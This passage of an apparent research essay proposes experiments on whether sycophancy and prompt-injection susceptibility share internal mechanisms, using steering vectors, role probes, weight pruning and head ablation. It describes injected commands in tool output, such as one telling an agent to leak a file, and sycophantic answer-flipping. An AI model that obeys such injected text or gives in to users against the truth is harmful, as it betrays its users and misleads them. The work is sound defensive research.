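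Even a clear joint rise could be a coincidence. The four checkpoints have three transitions between them, so if each behaviour had its largest rise at a random transition, the two would match a third of the time. They would match in all three series about 4% of the time. The true figure is higher, because SFT changes nearly everything about a model and because these series share parts of their recipes. Saving several checkpoints within SFT would show whether both behaviours rise at the same point and whether legitimate instruction-following rises with them.

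The preference stage allows a sharper test, using students that Blank and colleagues have already trained. Two of them started from the same SFT checkpoint and saw the same responses with opposite labels, and their flip rates were 35% and 0.6%. If sycophancy and susceptibility to injection share a mechanism, the first student should also be much easier to attack. But the second learned to prefer the responses of a far weaker model, so it may be worse at following any instruction, including injected ones. The other students could help separate these explanations, because their teachers differ in both ability and sycophancy. If the more sycophantic students were also more susceptible to injection, even among students equally good at following legitimate instructions, that would be much better evidence for a link than finding that both behaviours increase between two stages.

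## Directions inside the model

A language model represents each token of its input (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so each layer represents a token as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

If the model's activations just before sycophantic answers cluster away from those just before independent answers, the line from one cluster's centre to the other's is a sycophancy direction. Researchers could compute an injection direction in the same way, then check whether the two directions are similar and whether pushing the activations along one changes the behaviour associated with the other. The second check matters more, because directions that look unrelated can still affect the same behaviour.

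### Computing a sycophancy direction

Gupta and colleagues sort the prompts that contain a misleading cue by whether the model flips or resists, average the activations at the final token of each group, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}\,.$$

In two dimensions, if the flipped prompts averaged (3, 1) and the resisted ones (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0) and the direction (1, 0). The second number doesn't contribute to the direction because its average is the same in both groups.

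To test whether a direction for user suggestions works on new data, the researchers computed one from three datasets and tried it on a fourth. It ranked a random flipped prompt above a random resisted one 76–88% of the time, depending on the model. They also balanced the answer letters to check that the direction didn't just represent a preference for certain letters, and this changed the average ranking score across all the cues by at most about 4 percentage points. But the model was probably less confident in its answer on the flipped questions to begin with, so part of the direction may represent uncertainty.

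Shapira and colleagues instead compute a direction by subtracting activations under a neutral prompt from activations under a prompt with a wrong suggestion, whether or not the model follows it. Their direction therefore represents the presence of a suggestion more than giving in to it. They chose its sign by testing whether adding or subtracting it better restored the right answer, rather than assuming that they should subtract it.

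In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the most effective of three sycophancy vectors came from replies to which the researchers had added a short phrase of agreement or disagreement, such as an apology for the supposed mistake. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adds that researchers can record activations from the prompt, the answer or both, and can use the last token or an average over all tokens. Researchers comparing sycophancy with injection should make the same choices for both directions, because otherwise they could mistake a difference in method for a difference between the behaviours.

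### The right contrast for injection

For prompt injection, the counterparts of flipped and resisted prompts are injections the model obeyed and injections it ignored. Comparing injected text with clean text is easier because no attack has to succeed, but it mostly shows whether an injection is present.

Gupta and Tembey tested five methods that use a model's internal state to detect injections. The table gives the probability that each method scores a random attack above a random harmless text, separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it ignored. Random guessing would give 0.5.

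| What the method measures | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected versus clean text, at the final token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Outside text registering as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
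| Whether the agent has just encountered an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The first two methods detect ignored attacks more easily than obeyed ones, plausibly because a blatant injection is easy both to detect and to reject. If so, a direction from clean to injected text could point partly away from obedience, and its cosine similarity with a sycophancy direction could be negative even if the two behaviours shared a mechanism.

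The last method was also trained to detect exposure, yet it finds obeyed attacks more easily, so the pattern isn't universal. Still, BASIS, a study Gupta and Tembey cite, supports the general point. Its detector identified the presence of an injection perfectly, but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an accuracy of only 0.707 on this scale. A detector trained directly on success reached 0.953.

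Comparing obeyed attacks with ignored ones has its own confound, because the attacks that work may be worded differently. This problem is extreme for the strengthened attacks in Gupta and Tembey's collection, which all add a sentence presenting the command as authoritative. A direction computed from the attacks that Gemma obeyed would partly represent that added sentence.

A better design would place each command in many different pages. For each command, it would subtract the model's average activations when it ignores the command from those when it obeys, then average these differences across commands. This requires many successful injections, because an average of only a few points in thousands of dimensions is very noisy. At a 2% success rate, 1,000 attempts yield only about 20 successes.

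The proposed two-by-two experiment, which varies both the speaker and whether the sentence is a claim or a command, would provide better data. Every prompt ends with the same request for an answer letter, so researchers could read the activations at the same position and get a direction for each of the four cells. The user's commands would give a direction for ordinary obedience, and the tool's claims would give one for ordinary use of context. Unless the sycophancy and injection directions resemble each other more than they resemble those two, their similarity is weak evidence that both behaviors come from trying to please people.

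### How similar is similar?

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}\,,$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. In $n$ dimensions, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero. It is also tiny. Removing the sycophancy direction from an injection direction would remove only 0.1² = 1% of the latter's squared length. A study could truthfully report a highly significant overlap and still have found almost nothing.

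Noise works the other way, since it pulls the cosine between two estimated directions towards zero. To measure this, researchers can split their data in half, compute the direction from each half, and compare the two. Suppose the halves have a cosine of 0.8 for sycophancy and 0.7 for injection. Even if the true directions were identical, a sycophancy direction from half the data and an injection direction from half the data would have an expected cosine of only

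$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75 .$$

A measured cosine of 0.6 would then be 80% of the ceiling. Directions computed from the full data are less noisy and would have a ceiling of about 0.86, so the ceiling needs to match the amount of data used.

The figure of 0.016 also assumes that activations spread evenly in every dimension, which they don't. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th independent axis of the activations, random directions drawn with the same spread behave as if there were only

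$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

dimensions. If this came to 50, the standard deviation would be 0.14, and a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable.

Repeatedly shuffling the flipped and resisted labels and recomputing the direction each time gives a more realistic baseline. This accounts for the uneven spread, but not for things that any two behaviours might have in common, such as the model's uncertainty. So the study should also include directions for a few unrelated behaviours, such as answering in French or writing long replies. If sycophancy has a cosine of 0.3 with injection and 0.3 with answering in French, the first figure isn't evidence of a link.

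### Similar cues can have different directions

Gupta and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of misleading cue and compared the directions. Two of the cues were a wrong suggestion from the user and a fake earlier turn in which the model had already given a wrong answer. The cosine between their directions was −0.25 in Llama, 0.12 in Mistral, 0.33 in OLMo, 0.34 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, even though the two cues look very similar from outside the model.

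Noise can't explain the Llama result. Directions for the same cue from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.62 for the user's suggestion and 0.77 for the fake turn. Each final direction averages four datasets, so if the two cues shared the same underlying direction, their final directions should have had a cosine of about 0.9.

How much the directions for different cues overlap depends on the model. In Qwen, the directions for a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and two kinds of misleading worked example had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.85. In Llama, only one of the same six pairs had a similarity above 0.1. If one study finds that sycophancy and injection share a direction in Qwen, we should therefore be reluctant to assume the same of other models.

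These directions also affect behaviour. Gupta and colleagues subtracted a multiple of each direction from the final token's activations at every layer. For each model, they chose a strength that preserved at least 90% of its correct answers. This recovered 7–20% of the answers that the cues had flipped, compared with under 5% for a random direction at the same strength.

The effect is real but modest, which makes it harder to test on injection. If the sycophancy direction corrected 15% of sycophantic errors and worked equally well on injection, a 40% attack success rate would fall to 34%. With independent samples, a study would need about 1,000 attacks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

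The most instructive result comes from using one cue's direction to correct errors caused by another. These are the percentages of flipped answers recovered on the two models tested:

| Direction subtracted | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own | 29.2 | 18.5 |
| Another cue's (average) | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| Random | 0.8 | 4.4 |

In Llama, pushing against a cue with another cue's direction was about three-quarters as effective as using the cue's own, even though the directions that Gupta and colleagues computed for different cues on single datasets had an average cosine of only 0.07. Perhaps a small component shared by the directions produces most of the effect, or different directions affect the same later step. A third possibility is that a hard enough push against any of these cues weakens the influence of the whole prompt. This is a serious possibility because the push on Llama was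 five times as strong as the one that left 90% of correct answers intact.

There doesn't seem to be a single direction for following whatever the prompt suggests. In every case Gupta and colleagues evaluated, a cue's own direction separated flipped from resisted prompts better than a direction pooled from all the other cues.

### General role vectors rival targeted ones

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) reports a similar mismatch between a direction's angle and its effect. The team took vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from a public library. These vectors were built without sycophancy data, although the team used some to choose the steering strength. They compared these vectors with one built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, using philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion.

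On Gemma 2 27B, the targeted vector lowered the log-odds of agreeing with the user by 0.88, and the three role vectors lowered it by 0.60 on average, or 68% as much. On Qwen 3 32B, the figures were 1.97 and 1.93, or 98% as much. Yet no role vector's cosine similarity with the targeted vector exceeded 0.17 in absolute value. Kelkar and colleagues point out that this low similarity doesn't show that the vectors act through separate mechanisms.

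Some of the effect on Qwen comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Random vectors of the same strength as the targeted vector lowered the log-odds by 1.10 on average, more than half of the targeted vector's effect. Without this control, that share could have been wrongly attributed to a "sycophancy direction". On Gemma, random vectors had much less effect.

The team also pushed Gemma towards the roles of Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. If a general tendency to please causes sycophancy, these roles might be expected to increase it, but they changed it by an average of only 0.03 in log-odds. This is weak evidence against the approval-seeking hypothesis, because a vector's name is a poor guide to what it does. For example, the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy on both models, but on Qwen only when the researchers pushed the model away from those roles.

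Neither a low nor a high cosine similarity between the sycophancy and injection directions would show whether the two behaviors share a mechanism. The result would only help researchers decide which directions to steer with.

### Whose words does the model take them for?

The approval-seeking explanation of indirect injection assumes that the model sees the attacker as someone to please. In the role-confusion paper, Ye and colleagues developed a way to check part of this assumption. They placed the same passages of web text inside the markers for five roles: system message, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They trained a linear probe to identify the role from the activations. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect on the activations.

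The researchers then gave four models real user messages labelled as tool output. The probe gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being from the user, and at most 20% of being from a tool. If the models had relied on the label, the probe should have classified the messages as tool output.

This misreading also predicted whether attacks worked. An agent had to summarise web pages containing the same command to leak a file, framed in 212 different ways. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe's reading of the command as the user's was weakest, and 70% when it was strongest. Some framings explicitly attributed the text to the user, which might persuade a model for other reasons, but the probe's reading also predicted success among those framings alone.

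There are two reasons for caution. The probe has to divide its probability among five roles, so a high score for "user" may sometimes mean only that the text resembles none of the other four. Ye and colleagues also changed the wording of the attacks rather than the activations, so the misreading could accompany successful attacks without causing them to succeed.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a causal test. The researchers modified several models to rotate each token's initial vector by 90 degrees when the token is data, so the model can tell instructions from data at the first layer. When they gave the tokens of an injected command the unrotated vectors that mark instructions, without changing its words, the command succeeded almost twice as often.

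The same team trained a linear classifier to distinguish instructions from the material that accompanies them. In an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this "instruction" concept was active on 12% of all data tokens and on 39% of the tokens in injected commands. In the modified model, the figures were 5% and 15%. However, an injected command is phrased as an instruction, so activity on those tokens isn't necessarily a mistake. The classifier may not separate text that is phrased as a command from text that the model treats as a command to follow.

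No published study seems to have applied either tool to sycophancy, but it would be easy. If sycophantic models treat "I think it's Sydney" as an indirect request, the instruction concept should be more active on those words when the model changes its answer than when it keeps it. If they mistake the user's claim for their own conclusion, a role probe should rate the claim as more likely to be the model's own reasoning when the answer changes. If neither score differs between the two cases, both explanations of factual sycophancy become less plausible.

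### Steering one behaviour and measuring the other

The most direct test is to subtract the sycophancy direction and measure the attack success rate, then subtract the injection direction and measure the flip rate. Neither result seems to have been published. The nearest experiments either steer along a sycophancy direction and measure whether models refuse harmful requests, or steer against injection without testing sycophancy.

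*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studies a technique that adds a trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The training data exhibit the trait, but the vector already supplies it, so fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights. Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 89% for sycophancy after fine-tuning without the vector, and 28% with the strongest version of the technique.

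This large change in sycophancy had only a small effect on refusal. With the vector, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance stayed at 48% on the first benchmark and rose from 42% to 59% on the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise.

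Refusing a harmful request differs from resisting an injection, because the harmful request comes from the user, while an injected command comes from an outsider and is often harmless in itself. But a vector that represented a wish to please the user should affect refusal more than resistance to injection, since refusing is an obvious way to displease the user. The small, inconsistent effects are therefore mild evidence against a general pleasing direction.

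The same audit found much larger side effects for a vector associated with hallucination. Using it during fine-tuning cut harmful compliance from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model, although the model still hallucinated most of the time. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently eroded refusal, and the vector may have counteracted that. Few people would conclude from this that hallucination and harmful compliance share a mechanism, and the same inference would deserve equal scepticism if a sycophancy vector had a similar effect on susceptibility to prompt injection.

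*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) has some evidence in the other direction. Adding a sycophancy vector to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model while it answered made two standard jailbreak techniques work better, though the model still refused most plain harmful requests. The paper attributes effects like this to overlap with the refusal direction. Vectors that point away from refusal make attacks more successful, whatever trait they represent. In these jailbreaks, too, the attacker is the user, so greater willingness to please the user would be enough to explain the result.

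For prompt injection, *CounterSteer* (2026) applies a fitted direction only to the tokens of tool results. This reduced the attack success rate to 2.6%, compared with 19.1% for random directions of the same size. The paper tested so few random directions that even perfect separation from them isn't conventionally significant (p = 0.125). Some of the random directions also harmed the agent's ordinary work more than the fitted one did. Applying the same fitted direction to the tokens of the user's claim could test its effect on sycophancy with fairly little extra work.

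### Controls for a cross-steering test

Steering with a sycophancy direction can reduce a model's agreement with true statements as well as false ones. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) built a direction from chats in which the user spoke as a casual friend. Steering with it lowered agreement with well-established facts by only 3% in that setting, but from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt. If a direction like this also reduced injection, it might only have made the model more likely to disagree in general. Cross-steering experiments therefore need to measure how often the model accepts true claims under the same kind of prompt used for the attacks.

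Obedience to legitimate instructions needs its own control. Since *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) already uses steering to make models follow instructions better, a direction for instruction-following should be feasible. If $f$ is that direction, with length 1, researchers can remove it from the sycophancy direction $v$ and steer with what is left:

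$$v' = v - (v \cdot f)\,f .$$

If steering with $v$ reduces susceptibility to injection but steering with $v'$ doesn't, the effect probably came from reduced obedience. If $v'$ also reduces it, reduced obedience could still be the cause, because the role vectors show that a nearly perpendicular direction can have much the same effect. Researchers should also test directly whether the steered model still follows the user's own commands.

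One way to scale a cross-effect is to divide the sycophancy direction's effect on injection by the injection direction's own effect, after subtracting the effect of random directions from both. Suppose 40% of attacks succeed without steering, 36% with random directions, 30% with the sycophancy direction and 10% with the injection direction. In log-odds, the drops from the unsteered rate are 0.17, 0.44 and 1.79, so the ratio is (0.44 − 0.17) / (1.79 − 0.17) ≈ 0.17. The same calculation on the percentages that Gupta and colleagues recovered gives about 0.74 between different cues in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen. A ratio of 0.17 would suggest that sycophancy and injection have much less in common than those cues do, even if it was statistically significant.

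A comparison with random directions needs at least 19 of them to reach p = 0.05. The steering site also matters. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares steering each layer's attention heads (which move information between tokens), its feed-forward part, and its combined activations. A shared component in the attention heads could be hard to see in the combined activations that most studies use.

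A direction found from quiz answers may also have no effect on an agent, whether or not the behaviours share a mechanism. Gupta and colleagues asked for an immediate one-letter answer, but most agents reason before they act. In a pilot in which models reasoned first, the directions were much weaker and nearly perpendicular to the original ones. Researchers should first confirm that the direction still reduces sycophancy in the agent setting, because a null result on injection would otherwise be meaningless.

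### A sharper test

Role probes can help test whether sycophancy and susceptibility to injection are linked because the model mistakes injected text for the user's words and then responds sycophantically. If so, the sycophancy direction should have the most effect on injections that the probes classify as user text, and little effect on injections that the model obeys even though the probes correctly classify them as tool output.

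Researchers could split attacks into two groups by the probe's score and subtract the sycophancy direction from the model's activations on both. Suppose attacks that the model represents as the user's text succeed 60% of the time without steering and 35% with it, a drop of about 1.0 in log-odds, while the other attacks succeed 20% of the time without steering. If the link depends on the model mistaking an attack for the user's text, the second group's rate should stay near 20%. If steering makes the model resist all attacks, the same drop in log-odds would lower that rate to about 8%. The second group should not be too weak, because the 2% success rate that Ye and colleagues found for the lowest scores would leave almost nothing to reduce.

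If the samples are independent and the rate in the second group falls only from 20% to 19%, about 180 attacks in each of the four conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups. The researchers should match the groups for topic and for the harm the commands would do, since a model might handle dangerous commands differently regardless of who seems to be speaking.

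Ordinary instruction-following could also produce the predicted pattern, and the user's genuine commands can help test this. Suppose the model normally obeys 90% of those commands, and the success rate of injections that register as the user's falls from 60% to 35%. If obedience to genuine commands showed the same drop in log-odds, falling to about 76%, the direction would be one for obedience in general. If it stayed at 90%, ordinary instruction-following would be a poor explanation.

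A causal version of the test would keep the text the same and push the activations of the injected tokens away from "user" and towards "tool output". If the two behaviours are connected because the model mistakes injected text for the user's, this should lower the attack success rate and shrink any effect the sycophancy direction has on the attacks that still work. If that effect is as large as before, the sycophancy direction must affect injection by some other route.

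## Disabling parts of the model

A probe can predict from a model's activations that the model will agree with a user, even if the signal the probe uses has no effect on the answer. Disabling part of the model, known as ablation, is a better test of causation. If disabling certain components makes a model less sycophantic, and disabling randomly chosen similar components makes no difference, the original components helped produce the sycophancy.

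Probes can also look more general than they are. Shapira and colleagues trained one on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and it classified 99.4% of answers correctly on new questions with similar prompts. When the user objected after the model had answered, the probe's accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. It still tended to score sycophantic answers higher, but the original threshold no longer separated them from the rest.

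With prompt injection too, editing a signal that can be read from the activations doesn't always change behaviour. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that probes could still distinguish instructions from data when the content and format changed. Editing the activations at the injected text, or at the position just before the agent acts, reduced attack success, but the same kind of edit at random positions had little effect.

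### Removing 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues used ablation to test whether factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with in-context updating. Their method is a good template for testing prompt injection.

They collected 512 prompts each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on which the model had given in to the user. In half the prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other half only doubted the right one. The user's remark came with the question in half the prompts and after the model's first answer in the rest.

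They then estimated how much each weight contributed to the sycophantic answers. Let $\ell$ be the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to an answer. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by about

$$\Delta = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\,.$$

As an exaggerated example, if $w$ is 0.2 and the slope of the loss is −3, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.6, which multiplies the probability of the sycophantic answer by $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. The weight's pruning score is the average of $\Delta$ over the 512 prompts. A high score means removing the weight should make sycophantic answers less likely.

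Some of those weights may also matter for ordinary tasks. The researchers therefore computed a second score on 512 other examples, half general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and half factual questions without any pressure from the user. This score averages the absolute value of $\Delta$, because a weight that raises the loss on some ordinary tasks and lowers it on others would otherwise look harmless. They protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest second score in each weight matrix, roughly 350,000 weights in total for Llama.

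They ranked the pruning scores within each matrix to make them comparable, then set the 1,000 unprotected weights with the highest scores to zero. This is about one weight in every 7 million. As a control, they removed 1,000 random weights of similar magnitude from the same matrices.

The table shows the percentage of answers that changed under pressure from the user, on questions the researchers had not used to select the weights.

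| Kind of pressure | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in the selection | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Same wording, new dataset | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| User wants a particular answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| User objects after the model answers | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| User argues for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

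Pruning reduced sycophancy in every row, including under kinds of pressure not used in the selection. Random pruning changed none of these rates by more than half a percentage point. On 12 tests of reading, knowledge, code and learning from examples, the targeted pruning lowered no score by more than 3.7 points in either model. Steering lowered the first Llama figure only to 55.0% and cut the model's trivia accuracy from 62.4% to 21.6%.

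### The pruned models also ignore better sources

The pruned models were also less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools. When Llama's initial answer was wrong, a correct answer from a credible source raised the log-odds of that answer by 6.14 before pruning and by only 2.86 after. In Qwen, this shift fell from 24.86 to 18.72.

In Llama, pruning cut the effect of a user's wrong claim by 35% and that of a credible source's wrong claim by 40%. In Qwen, the cuts were 42% and 36%. The removed weights seem to help the model act on claims in the prompt, largely regardless of who makes them. If they had mainly served to please the user, pruning should have reduced the user's influence much more than that of other sources.

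This agrees with the team's behavioural experiments, in which credible sources had more influence than users, but it is stronger evidence about mechanism because the researchers changed the model itself. It also makes approval-seeking a less plausible explanation for this form of sycophancy, although a model could still have learned to rely more on these weights because raters liked agreement.

The effect did not transfer consistently to other kinds of sycophancy. Overly positive feedback stayed about the same in Llama (49.4% before pruning, 49.9% after) and rose in Qwen (42.2% to 47.9%). When users pushed back on a moral judgement, Llama reversed the judgement slightly less often after pruning (33% to 28%), and Qwen's rate barely changed.

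Several of the social sycophancy tests could not easily detect a change because the original models already scored 90% or more. Llama's drop in the first row of the table is about 0.8 in log-odds, which would lower a score of 97% only to about 93%. The feedback results are better evidence of separate mechanisms because those scores had plenty of room to fall.

### Do the same weights turn up twice?

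Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using 512 prompts in which the model had followed a credible source and the user expressed no opinion. The sycophancy set contained 30.2% of the 1,000 weights selected this way in Qwen and 38.8% in Llama.

The method does not select exactly the same weights each time, even for the same behaviour, so these figures are less low than they look. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered an average of 69.9% of the same weights in Qwen and 84.7% in Llama. The overlap between sycophancy and updating is a little under half of the overlap between two selections for the same behaviour.

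As a baseline, the researchers also selected weights for recalling trivia. This set shared only 0.7% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Qwen and 1.0% in Llama. Chance would be too low a baseline, because two random sets of 1,000 from about 7 billion weights would share 0.0001 weights on average. Almost any two tasks would exceed that and appear to share a mechanism.

But the trivia questions were open-ended, while the other two selections used multiple-choice questions. Some of the shared weights might just help a model switch to an option that the prompt names. This can't be the whole explanation, since half of the sycophancy examples expressed doubt about the right option without naming another. Selecting weights using prompts that mention a wrong option without endorsing it would show how much of the overlap comes from the mention alone. An injection study would need the same control.

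### Adapting the test to prompt injection

The first step takes little work, because the parts to prune for sycophancy have already been selected. Researchers could run the same injections on the original, pruned and randomly pruned versions of each model. They would also need to measure how often each version obeys the same commands when they come from the user, because the team's 12 tests do not include a dedicated test of instruction-following.

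If injection depended on the removed weights as much as sycophancy does, removing them should lower a 40% attack success rate by the same 0.8 in log-odds, to about 23%. With independent samples, detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 110 attacks on each version of the model. If the effect were a third as large, the rate would fall to 34%, and detecting the drop would take more than 900 attacks on each version.

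The multiple-choice injections from the proposed two-by-two experiment would be a good start, since the weights were selected using one-letter answers. The injections should ask for B whatever the correct answer is. A model could read a plain "answer B" as a claim that B is correct, and the pruned models already pay less attention to claims from tools, so a drop in obedience could just repeat that finding.

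The second step is to repeat the selection using injections that the model obeyed. If 20% of attacks succeed, collecting 512 examples takes about 2,560 attempts. The study should again limit answers to one letter. In a long reply or a tool call, most of the loss would come from ordinary words and formatting, and the method might select weights for writing tool calls.

Researchers would then compare the injection set with the sycophancy set, and with sets selected from the user's commands and the tool's claims. If the injection set shared 30% of its weights with the sycophancy set, 60% with the set for the user's commands, and 75% with a second injection set selected the same way, injection would share some weights with sycophancy but mostly look like ordinary obedience.

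A low overlap would not rule out a shared mechanism. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a small set of neurons that other researchers had linked to false answers. Suppressing the set changed the model's accuracy, but other neurons also carried the relevant signal, because the method had picked representatives from groups of correlated neurons. The selections for sycophancy and prompt injection could likewise pick different members of the same group. The pruning score treats weights differently from that method, but it evaluates each weight separately, so it can also miss one that matters only in combination with others.

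So the sets also need a causal test. Researchers should remove the weights selected from obeyed injections and see whether the flip rate falls. They could also remove only the shared weights and, in a separate run, an equal number found only in the sycophancy set. If removing the shared weights reduced both behaviours and removing the others reduced only sycophancy, that would be good evidence that the shared weights contribute to both.

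### Protection can hide the answer

Half of the protected tasks are general instructions. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce sycophancy without damaging the model, but it is a problem for testing a link with injection. A model may use the same weights to follow injected commands as it does to follow legitimate ones. If sycophancy also relies on those weights, perhaps because the model treats "I think it's Sydney" as a request, the procedure protects them from pruning. Pruning could then leave susceptibility to injection unchanged even though the two behaviours share a mechanism.

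The obvious remedy is to run the selection twice, once with the general instructions in the protected set and once without them. Both runs should keep the factual questions in that set, because otherwise the method might remove weights the model needs to answer any multiple-choice question. It would also help to count how many of the highest-scoring sycophancy weights the protection excludes and compare that with the count for an unrelated behaviour, since large weights may score highly on almost everything.

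Suppose that with full protection, attack success falls only from 40% to 39% and the model still obeys 90% of the user's commands. If dropping the instruction examples lowers attack success to 20% and obedience to 70%, the weights that full protection had kept from being disabled mostly support obedience in general. But if attack success falls to 20% while obedience stays near 90%, those weights support a narrower mechanism that the two behaviours share. A study that ran only the fully protected version would report no link in either case.

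### Silencing attention heads

Disabling components sometimes makes a model more sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked attention heads by how much each head's output changed when a user's stated answer was wrong instead of right ("I believe the answer is... Am I correct?"). A second ranking used plain true and false statements with no user opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance.

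Setting the output of those 13 heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but changed accuracy at judging plain statements only from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that a sycophantic model detects the error but agrees anyway.

In this model, the heads reduce sycophancy, whereas the weights in the pruning experiment increase it. If disabling the heads also made injections more successful, the heads would be a safeguard against both behaviours, but that would not mean that a tendency to please causes both.

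Silencing the heads would probably not raise injection success much for bare commands. A false claim in a tool result could trigger a signal for false statements, but a command to approve a CV is neither true nor false. The success rate should therefore rise more for injections that supply false information.

Pandey's results on opinions weakly support the same conclusion. Silencing heads that ranked highly on all three tasks had a small effect on how often models agreed with contested claims that have no factual answer, and the direction of the effect varied by model. However, Gemma already agreed with well over 90% of those claims, so its agreement rate could hardly rise.

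A simpler explanation for the main result is that silencing the heads makes Gemma answer "yes" more often. One end of the direction these heads share favours words like "yes" and "agreed", and the other favours "none" and "nothing". The accuracy test used "true" or "false" answers, so it might miss a bias towards "yes". Any follow-up should measure how often the model also agrees with correct users and whether it answers "yes" to unrelated questions.

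The effect also varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, which already agreed with wrong users 100% of the time, silencing the corresponding heads *lowered* sycophancy by 61 points. Accuracy on plain statements stayed at 50%, but that is chance level, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy, which Pandey attributes to low baseline sycophancy in one model and backup pathways in the other.

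An injection test should therefore first measure how silencing the selected heads affects sycophancy in the same model. It should also include control heads with similarly large output weights. In Gemma, such controls shifted the log-odds of agreement by 0.61, compared with 3.91 for the selected heads. In Mistral-7B, the shifts were much closer, at 0.31 for the controls and 0.45 for the selected heads.

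Partly reducing the output of attention heads may not be enough to show whether they matter. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), removing selected heads completely made a model comply with fewer harmful requests and mostly preserved its behaviour on harmless ones. Halving their output had weak and inconsistent effects. If a partial reduction doesn't change susceptibility to injection, researchers should try full removal before concluding that the heads don't matter.

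### Two nearby results

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a joint effect. The researchers selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in six models, choosing those whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions, and multiplied that activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to users who disagreed, and comply with harmful requests. Lower factors generally had the opposite effect, although the behaviors did not always change steadily with the factor.

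Gao and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency towards "over-compliance". This looks like the shared mechanism that the approval-seeking hypothesis predicts, but none of the four tests measures obedience to legitimate instructions or to commands in outside text. The neurons also predicted wrong answers in the base models, so their role probably began before training on human ratings. It would be easy to add an injection test to this experiment, to see whether the tendency extends to injection, and a set of harmless instructions, to see whether it is more than ordinary obedience.

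Another approach starts from prompt injection and restricts only what each attention head can read, leaving the rest of the head working. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a gate for each head that scales the attention the head gives to untrusted text. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command, and its gate multiplies the command's share by 0.1, the request ends up with 0.5 / 0.55 = 91% of the attention. On GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest of a set of trained attacks succeeded 97% of the time without the gates and 10% with them. Scores on standard tests stayed close to the original model's.

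These gates could provide a quick test of sycophancy because the person running the model decides which text counts as untrusted. Researchers could label the user's "I think it's Sydney" as untrusted and leave the rest of the question unlabeled. If the flip rate then fell sharply, the user's claim and injected commands would seem to influence the model through some of the same heads. If it didn't, the gates would be blocking commands but not claims. The model should still be able to report what the user said, since otherwise the gates may just have hidden the sentence.

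Shilov and colleagues also switched off groups of gates to see what different heads do, but the test can't yet show which heads make a model obey injections, because only 0.86% of the attacks succeeded even without any gates. A comparison with the heads behind sycophancy would need stronger attacks.

### Reading the outcomes

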